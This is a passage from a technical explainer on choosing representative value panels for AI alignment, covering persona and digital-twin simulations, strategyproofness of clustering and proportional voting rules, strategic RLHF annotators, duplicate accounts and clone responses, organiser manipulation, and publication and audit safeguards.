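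The study used one small model, Phi-3 Mini, and larger models may do better. It also compared group averages, and the model answered each question separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose answers could be checked for consistency. Williams and colleagues suggest having the model answer each question given its earlier answers, which would produce complete simulated respondents.

Persona prompting also made the answers less varied than those of real group members, sometimes so much that the model gave the same answer nearly every time. Sorensen and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson on how language models flatten identity groups in this way. Like a cluster centre, a flattened persona removes the differences among the people it represents. This loss may be harder to notice in a persona, since a fluent answer from "a conservative"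 looks more like a real person than a row of averages does.

### Simulated individuals

A *digital twin* is a language model set up to answer as one person would, based on that person's earlier answers. If twins worked well, a developer could choose real people as panel members and use their twins to answer every new question.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They compared the people's new answers with those of their digital twins on 164 outcomes. *Accuracy* is 1 minus the average gap between person and twin, as a share of the scale. *Correlation* measures whether people who score higher than others have twins that also score higher than other twins.

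| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did; the difference of 0.002 was not statistically significant. They did raise the correlation to 0.197, but that is still weak. The best variant, with less randomness in the model's output, reached 0.232. Switching to newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve results overall.

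High accuracy is easy to achieve. On a scale from 0 to 40, a simulation that answered 2 for all 100 people on the line would be 84% accurate overall but only 5% accurate for the ten people at 40. A developer should compare a figure like 75% with the same model's score when it has no information about anyone.

The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average the twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they imitated. Suppose a simulation reduces variation by moving everyone on the line halfway towards the average of 6.8. The simulated positions still correlate perfectly with the real ones, and k-means finds the same clusters, but the profile for the people at 40 is now at 23.4. Clustering simulated people can therefore find the right groups and still represent the most unusual ones with views much milder than their own.

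The twins also tended to be more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Compared with the real people's answers, the twins' answers systematically showed more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and less concern that online ad targeting intrudes on privacy. This bias is a serious flaw in a panel meant to represent what people want from AI systems.

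In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) got better results with 500 participants in a long-running German household survey. Their best twins had an accuracy of 78.8% and a correlation of 0.590 on 183 questions whose answers the models had not seen. The most likely reason for the better results is that these questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins, while Peng and colleagues tested theirs on new studies. Many of the German survey's topics, such as employment and family, are also more factual than values. Its results are a reasonable guide to how well twins can fill gaps in a survey, but those of Peng and colleagues are a better guide to how well a twin would answer an unfamiliar question.

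The two studies also had different results for summaries. With the full record available, Kinzinger and Hartmann's twins were more accurate when the model was given the person's past answers than when it was given a narrative summary of them. Peng and colleagues found that a summary a tenth as long as the record worked about as well as the full record, but their summary included test scores and percentile ranks. These findings and Sorensen and colleagues' results suggest keeping the original answers even when the panel consists of written profiles. People can read and correct the profiles, while the system can use the answers to make predictions.

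People at the extremes remain the hardest to simulate. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models a person's social media posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. Neither including the posts nor adding more of them consistently improved the predictions. The models did better for people near the middle of a trait's range than for people at the ends, where they often gave answers close to the middle, or did well at one end and badly at the other. The study tested personality rather than values, and its models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now at least two years old.

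Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's trait scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 turned these scores into consistent answers more clearly than the other models did, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. At least for those traits, a model could follow an explicit profile better than it could infer one from posts. It is therefore safer to ask a panel member with unusual views to write or correct their profile than to let a model guess it.

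## Manipulation by participants and organisers

People who know how a developer will choose a panel may have a reason to answer dishonestly. The k-means panel for the 100 people on the line has profiles at 1, 20 and 40, and the 80 people at 0 and 2 share the profile at 1. Suppose the survey accepts any number, and all 40 people at 0 report −2. The average of the 80 reports is then 0, so the shared profile moves to where those 40 people want it. If the 40 people at 2 respond by reporting 4, the average returns to 1. Neither group has gained, but if one went back to honest answers while the other kept lying, the profile would move to the other group's true position.

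Lying too much can backfire. If the people at 0 reported −9 and everyone else was honest, k-means would stop merging the two large groups and choose profiles at −9, 2 and 30. The closest profile to the people at 0 would then be 2 points away, twice as far as when they were honest.

One person can also distort the panel by lying. If someone at 0 reports −45, k-means gives that report its own profile and makes the people at 20 and 40 share one at 30. The false profile itself doesn't affect anyone else if the assistant answers each user from the nearest profile. But if the developer averages the three profiles equally, the average falls from 20.3 to −4.7, much closer to the liar's true position. Weighting the profiles by their share of respondents would limit this effect, because the false profile would have a weight of only 1%.

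Restricting answers to a scale from 0 to 40 would stop both of these lies, but it would favour people who have room to exaggerate. The people at 2 could still report 4 and pull the shared profile to 2, while the people at 0 could not report a lower number to offset this.

### Why a median is harder to move

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting their values. When a developer needs only one profile and people differ along a single scale, the median is strategyproof. The median of the 100 people is 2. Someone at 0 is already below the median, so reporting −2 or −2,000 wouldn't change it. They could move it only by reporting a value above 2, and that would move it further from 0.

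This protection disappears when a developer divides people into clusters and takes the median of each, because a lie can change the clusters. Suppose eight people are choosing two profiles. Five are at 0, two are at 3 and one is at 10. The panel with the smallest total distance has profiles at 0 and 10, so the two people at 3 are three points from the nearest profile. If one of them reports 5, the best panel becomes 0 and 5. The liar is then two points from the nearest profile, and the person at 10 is five points from it instead of zero.

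In *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (2013), Dimitris Fotakis and Christos Tzamos showed how hard this is to fix in the equivalent problem of placing public facilities along a road. They looked for strategyproof rules that involve no chance, treat everyone alike, and keep the total distance within some fixed multiple of the minimum. With two facilities and at least five people, the only such rule puts the facilities at the two most extreme reports. Its total distance can be up to n − 2 times the minimum for n people, or 98 times for 100 people. With three or more facilities, no such rule exists.

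A developer who gives up the limit on total distance has a better option, at least on a line. The developer can sort the 100 people by position and use the positions of the 17th, 50th and 83rd as profiles, which gives a panel at 0, 2 and 20. The argument for the median applies to each profile separately, since a lie can only push a profile away from the liar. No quota-sized group can block the panel either, because people who would all prefer some other point must be between two neighbouring profiles or beyond the outermost ones, and none of these gaps contains more than 32 people. The drawback is that the panel would stay the same even if the people at 40 were at 4,000. The method also needs everyone to fit on one scale, and people's values rarely do.

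### Proportional rules can't be strategyproof

For committee elections with approval ballots, the conflict between proportionality and honesty is a theorem, first published in 2018. Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, proved that no rule without randomness can meet three weak conditions:

- **Proportionality.** If a full quota of people approve only one candidate, and nobody else approves that candidate, the candidate gets a place.
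- **Strategyproofness.** Nobody can gain by leaving approved candidates off their ballot. A gain means keeping every approved candidate who would have won anyway and adding at least one more.
- **Weak efficiency.** The panel never includes a candidate whom nobody approves if there are enough others to fill it.

The theorem applies when the panel has at least three places, there are more candidates than places, and the number of people is a multiple of the number of places. It holds whether the panel is made up of statements, reward functions or people.

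The core of the proof is a case with three people, three places and candidates a, b, c and d, so each person is a full quota. If a rule meets the conditions, proportionality gives places to c and d in the first row of the table, and the third place goes to a or b. If we call that winner a, the rest of the table follows.

| Row | Person 1 approves | Person 2 approves | Person 3 approves | Panel the rule must choose |
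|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | c | d | a, c, d |
| 2 | b | a, c | d | b, c, d |
| 3 | b | a | c, d | a, b, d |
| 4 | b | a, d | c | a, b, c |
| 5 | b | d | a, c | b, c, d |
| 6 | b | c, d | a | a, b, d |
| 7 | b | c | a, d | a, b, c |

The step from row 1 to row 2 uses an intermediate case in which person 2 approves both a and c while the others vote as in row 1. The rule must choose both a and c in this case, along with d. Otherwise person 2 could gain by lying, since dropping a would recreate row 1, where both a and c win. Person 1, who approves a and b, now has only a on the panel. If person 1 dropped a, the ballots would match row 2, where proportionality gives places to b and d. If a took the third place, person 1 would have gained b by lying, so the third place must go to c.

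Repeating this reasoning leads to row 7. If person 1 then approves a and b again, while the others vote as in row 7, the rule must choose a, b and c, because otherwise person 1 would gain by dropping a. Person 3 approves a and d but has only a on the panel. By dropping a, person 3 recreates row 1, where a and d both win, so the rule is not strategyproof after all.

Peters found the contradiction with a program that searches for rules satisfying a list of logical conditions, then simplified the result by hand. The program found rules that meet the conditions in some small cases where the number of people is not a multiple of k, the number of places. These exceptions are of limited help, because a similar theorem holds under the slightly lower Droop quota for any number of people from k² upwards, which includes 100 people and three places. Aiming for diversity doesn't avoid the contradiction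 either, because the main theorem still holds if the rule only has to give one place to each of up to k separate camps.

The conflict also arises when one candidate can fill several places, much as one profile can carry extra weight. Delemazure, Demeulemeester and colleagues (2022) proved this for elections in which people approve parties, in *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections*. They then considered a weaker requirement, that the people with the strongest grievance, those who approve none of the winning parties, cannot gain by lying. Most common rules fail even this. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which maximises the number of people with at least one approved panel member, meets it but does not guarantee proportionality.

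A developer can avoid the conflict by drawing panel members uniformly at random and using their reported values. Lying then cannot improve anyone's chance of selection, and those selected do best by reporting their true values. The conflict may also be avoidable in special cases. Peters's program found no impossibility for small elections in which candidates lie on a line and everyone approves an unbroken stretch of it, which is consistent with the success of the 17th, 50th and 83rd positions.

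### Free-riding

The usual way to exploit a proportional rule is *free-riding*, which means leaving a candidate off your ballot because other people's votes will elect that candidate anyway. Peters gives an example with Proportional Approval Voting (PAV), which gives a panel less credit for each further member that a voter approves. Five people are choosing three profiles. Three approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. PAV picks a, b and c, with a score of 8.5 against 8.17 for a, b and d. If one of the last two people approves only d, the scores become 7 and 7.33, so PAV instead picks a, b and d, the three profiles the free-rider wanted.

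Leaving an approved candidate off the ballot to free-ride is risky for someone who doesn't know how others will vote, because that candidate might lose. *Trading Proportionality for Strategic Robustness in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Sinay and Gonen, 2026) calculates how many other ballots a person must see before free-riding under PAV can be *safe*, meaning that it might help and cannot lose the person any approved panel member. With n people and k places, seeing n/k ballots, rounded up, can be enough. If that many people approve only candidate a, then a is certain to win, so someone who approves a and b can safely drop a and give b a full point instead of half a point. Seeing one ballot fewer than n/(k + 1), rounded down, is never enough.

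With 1,000 people and ten places, these limits are 100 and 89 ballots. With 50 places, 20 ballots can be enough, so larger panels are easier to exploit. Sinay and Gonen's upper limit requires the ballots to follow a convenient pattern, which a random set of 100 ballots would rarely do. But people willing to take a small risk need much less information.

Sinay and Gonen also propose a family of rules that make free-riding harder by reducing the penalty for having several approved members. A person's j-th approved member adds d/(j + d − 1) to the score, so d = 1 gives PAV. The table shows results for 1,000 people and ten places.

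| d | Value of first, second and third approved member | Group size that guarantees representation | Most ballots a person can see without ever having a safe lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (PAV) | 1, 1/2, 1/3 | 100 | 89 |
| 2 | 1, 2/3, 1/2 | 200 | 152 |
| 3 | 1, 3/4, 3/5 | 300 | 199 |

This seems a poor trade for a panel meant to protect minorities. Raising d from 1 to 2 doubles the size a group needs, while a developer could instead keep ballots secret until voting closes.

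Free-riding is also possible when a panel makes a series of linked decisions and tracks whose preferences have prevailed so far. A voter can pretend to oppose a popular option to gain influence over later decisions. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) proves that this can work under every rule in the two large families it studies, except the rule that maximises total satisfaction. The paper also shows that free-riding can backfire, because an early lie may change the next decision in the voter's favour but two later ones against them.

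Lackner and colleagues simulated 1,000 elections with 20 voters and 20 issues, and tested every opportunity to free-ride on a single issue. Of the lies that made any difference to the liar, an average of 3.7% left the liar worse off under a version of PAV that decides one issue at a time, and 17.2% did under a similar version of leximin, which puts the least satisfied voters first. They consider the risk significant, but a 3.7% risk seems unlikely to deter many people. Complexity may be a better deterrent, since working out whether free-riding will benefit the voter under sequential PAV is NP-complete even with full knowledge of everyone's votes. With more voters, each individual is also less likely to change anything, so organised groups become the main concern.

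*Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026) tested four rules that divide a budget among candidates, which resembles dividing weight among profiles. In simulations with ten candidates and up to 100 voters, at least one voter who knew all the ballots could often gain by lying under each of the four rules, and almost always under two of them.

How much a lie achieves matters as well as how common it is. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures manipulation by the number of extra votes that a lie is worth. By this measure, the Borda count, which awards points by position in each voter's ranking, does better than other rules when there are many voters, although several earlier studies found it unusually easy to manipulate. How PAV and the Method of Equal Shares would score is still unknown.

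### Strategic labelling

Annotators who compare AI responses can also lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who each want the trained system to follow their own reward function, assumed to be a weighted sum of known features of a response.

Suppose one annotator cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. Response A scores 1/2 on both features, and response B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on politeness. A system that maximises total reward picks A, for a total of 1 against 3/4 for B. If the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity, the apparent totals become 1/2 for A and 3/4 for B. The system then picks B, and the first annotator gets 3/4 instead of 1/2. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can also succeed under MaxMin-RLHF, which trains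 a chatbot for the worst-off group.

In the worst case, a single dishonest annotator can destroy almost all of the system's value to everyone else by claiming to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but happens to accompany the response they slightly prefer. In the proof, the other annotators' preferences are so weak that together they add up to no more than the strongest preference one person can claim. The example proves that existing methods offer no guarantee against this, but it doesn't show that one dishonest annotator among thousands would normally matter.

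Strategyproofness can lead to much worse outcomes here too. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can produce a system with only 1/k of the best possible total reward, where k is now the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting. It implies that if a rule without randomness can choose among at least three options and is strategyproof for every possible set of rankings, it must always choose the favourite of one fixed voter. Suppose there are ten annotators, and that voter's favourite response is worth 1 to them and nothing to the other nine. If everyone's second choice is the same response, worth almost 1 to each, the rule produces a total reward of 1 when nearly 10 was possible.

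Their remedy is called *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's feature weights from their choices, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature separately.
3. For each way the system could behave, find the lowest reward consistent with the margins of error.
4. Choose the behaviour for which this lowest reward is highest.

The method needs the system to be able to vary each feature independently, but real features often go together, as when detailed answers tend to be long. When the system can vary them independently, the best behaviour depends only on whether the median annotator wants more or less of each feature, and annotators can't change that by exaggerating. Errors in the estimates leave some room for manipulation, but the possible gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator if the comparisons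 cover the system's possible behaviours well.

The median can also leave minorities without influence. Suppose 60% of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +3. The average is 0.6, so the feature would raise total reward, but the median is −1 however many annotators there are. Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee that the method approaches the best total reward relies on the median approaching the average, which doesn't happen when opinion is this lopsided. On each feature, the median follows the majority, which is what proportional methods try to prevent.

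### When ordinary training is strategyproof

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) makes standard training look less vulnerable to manipulation. It analyses a single model trained on pooled comparisons, without a record of who made them. It assumes that preferences are weighted sums of features and that the system will face the same mix of prompts as in training. Under these assumptions, it proves that the model on average benefits or harms each person exactly as much as a system that answers every prompt by picking a random annotator and copying their choice.

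If annotators always choose the response they prefer, the system is strategyproof, because an annotator who picks the other response only makes the system more likely to give the answer they like less. If each annotator also has the same weight on every prompt, the result matches a *random dictatorship*, a lottery that picks one person and follows that person's preferences.

The two papers' results differ because they study different systems. Kleine Buening and colleagues' system always picks the response with the highest estimated total, so participants can gain by exaggerating how much they care. The model that Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse varies its answers, so only the direction of each choice counts. A developer who trains a reward model on pooled data and then optimises a chatbot to maximise its score can't rely on Wojtowicz and colleagues' result.

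Honest annotators who waver also weaken the result. Someone who mildly prefers A might choose it 60% of the time, which moves the system's answers on the comparisons they judge 10 points from an even split. Choosing A every time would move those answers 50 points.

A random dictatorship can also serve people badly. If a few people feel very strongly about something and the majority leans slightly the other way, a random dictatorship usually follows the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss of total welfare can be arbitrarily large, although it was limited in their four datasets, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. In the chatbot data, some of the 2,387 annotators did worse than if the system had chosen its answers at random.

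### False demographics and duplicate accounts

Volunteers for a citizens' assembly can lie about who they are. In the earlier example, where 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates compete for five places each, a graduate who claims to have no degree raises their chance of selection from about 6% to 24%. In *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (2024), Bailey Flanigan and colleagues found that LEXIMIN, the lottery that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible, is highly vulnerable to such lies, because a volunteer who claims a rare and badly needed combination of features may get a very high chance of a place. Flanigan and colleagues propose lotteries that limit the highest chances of selection, so that the gain from lying shrinks as the pool of volunteers grows.

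Organisers can check a person's age or degree, but not how worried they are about climate change. Targets for values make a panel more representative if people answer honestly, but they are also the easiest to cheat.

Duplicate accounts threaten any method that counts people. If the ten people at 40 on the line opened 35 fake accounts, they would appear to be 45 of the 135 participants, which is exactly the quota for one of three places. The extra accounts would gain them nothing under k-center, which ignores group size, but k-center would give a place to a single fake account with a sufficiently extreme position. Developers should therefore focus on verifying identities if they use a proportional rule and on checking extreme answers if they use k-center.

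### Near-identical statements

A group can also gain places on the panel by adding near-duplicate candidates. Under PAV, a single extra copy of the profile at 0 is enough to give the 80 people at 0 and 2 all three places. Duplicate statements also affect clustering by votes. If a campaign submits ten versions of a statement, disagreement over that statement counts ten times in the squared distance between two people.

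Near-identical copies of a response can also change the ranking a reward model learns. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite research showing that standard training implicitly ranks responses by the Borda count, which here amounts to their average win rate against the other responses. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, split evenly between A and C, and prefer B to C 60% of the time. A's average is 55% and B's is 50%, so A ranks higher. If the data contain three nearly identical versions of C, A's average falls to 52.5% and B's rises to 55%, so B ranks higher even though the annotators' preferences between A and B are the same.

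Ariel Procaccia, Benjamin Schiffer and Shirley Zhang show in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that a standard way of fitting reward models is sensitive to near-duplicates. They propose giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In the example, giving each version of C a third of the usual weight restores the original averages.

The remedy depends on a good measure of similarity. A filter based on an embedding that mostly captures wording could treat opposing statements with similar wording as copies and reduce the influence of both. A campaign could also avoid the filter by rewording its copies.

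### The organiser's choices

Organisers can influence a panel without falsifying any answers, because they choose the number of places, the questions, the embedding, the list of candidates and the random seed (the number that determines a computer's "random" choices). Each choice can favour a particular result while looking reasonable. An organiser can remove a proportional panel's guarantee to a group that makes up exactly 10% of the population by offering nine places instead of ten. They can also make two camps look alike by asking few questions about what divides them. If each of the five choices has four defensible options, an organiser can search 1,024 combinations for a panel that suits them.

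The seed is the easiest choice to abuse because no seed is more reasonable than another. A random draw of three of the 100 people on the line has a 0.7% chance of taking all three from the 20 people at positions 20 and 40. An organiser who privately tries 100 seeds has a 51% chance of finding such a panel, and one who tries 500 has a 97% chance. The published panel would be a possible result of a fair lottery, but it would include nobody from the other 80% of the population. The seed can also determine which panel k-means produces.

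Some of this power exists even when nobody intends to use it. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that pooled training already weights people differently through the choice of who labels the data. They argue that measuring how each choice affects people's welfare would at least make these decisions visible and open to challenge.

### Publication and audit

The most direct safeguard is for the organiser to publish and commit to the method before collecting answers. This includes the number of places, the questions, the exact version of the embedding model, the rule for accepting candidates and the selection procedure. The random seed should come from a public lottery held after the data are final, because an organiser who knew it earlier could change the draw by adding or removing one respondent.

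Publishing the selection method in advance stops an organiser from choosing one after seeing the results. It is less effective against an organiser who can predict the results from a pilot survey, and participants can use the published method to work out which lies will succeed. Knowing the method helps them little with a uniform random draw, but a lot with k-means or PAV. For those two methods, an organiser can publish the rule but keep individual answers and any running totals private until voting closes.

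An independent audit can find problems that publication doesn't prevent. Auditors with access to the original answers can rerun the selection, look for duplicate accounts and test other reasonable settings. The organiser's choices probably didn't create a profile that appears in 95% of the resulting panels, but the organiser should have to explain why the panel includes a profile that appears in only 5%. The auditors need their own measure of similarity and access to sensitive personal data, and they may find a problem only after the system is in use.

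Neither safeguard can detect a plausible but false answer or show which questions an organiser should have asked. Dividing the choices between several parties would reduce the second problem. For example, participants could propose the questions, and an outside body could choose the embedding before seeing any answers.
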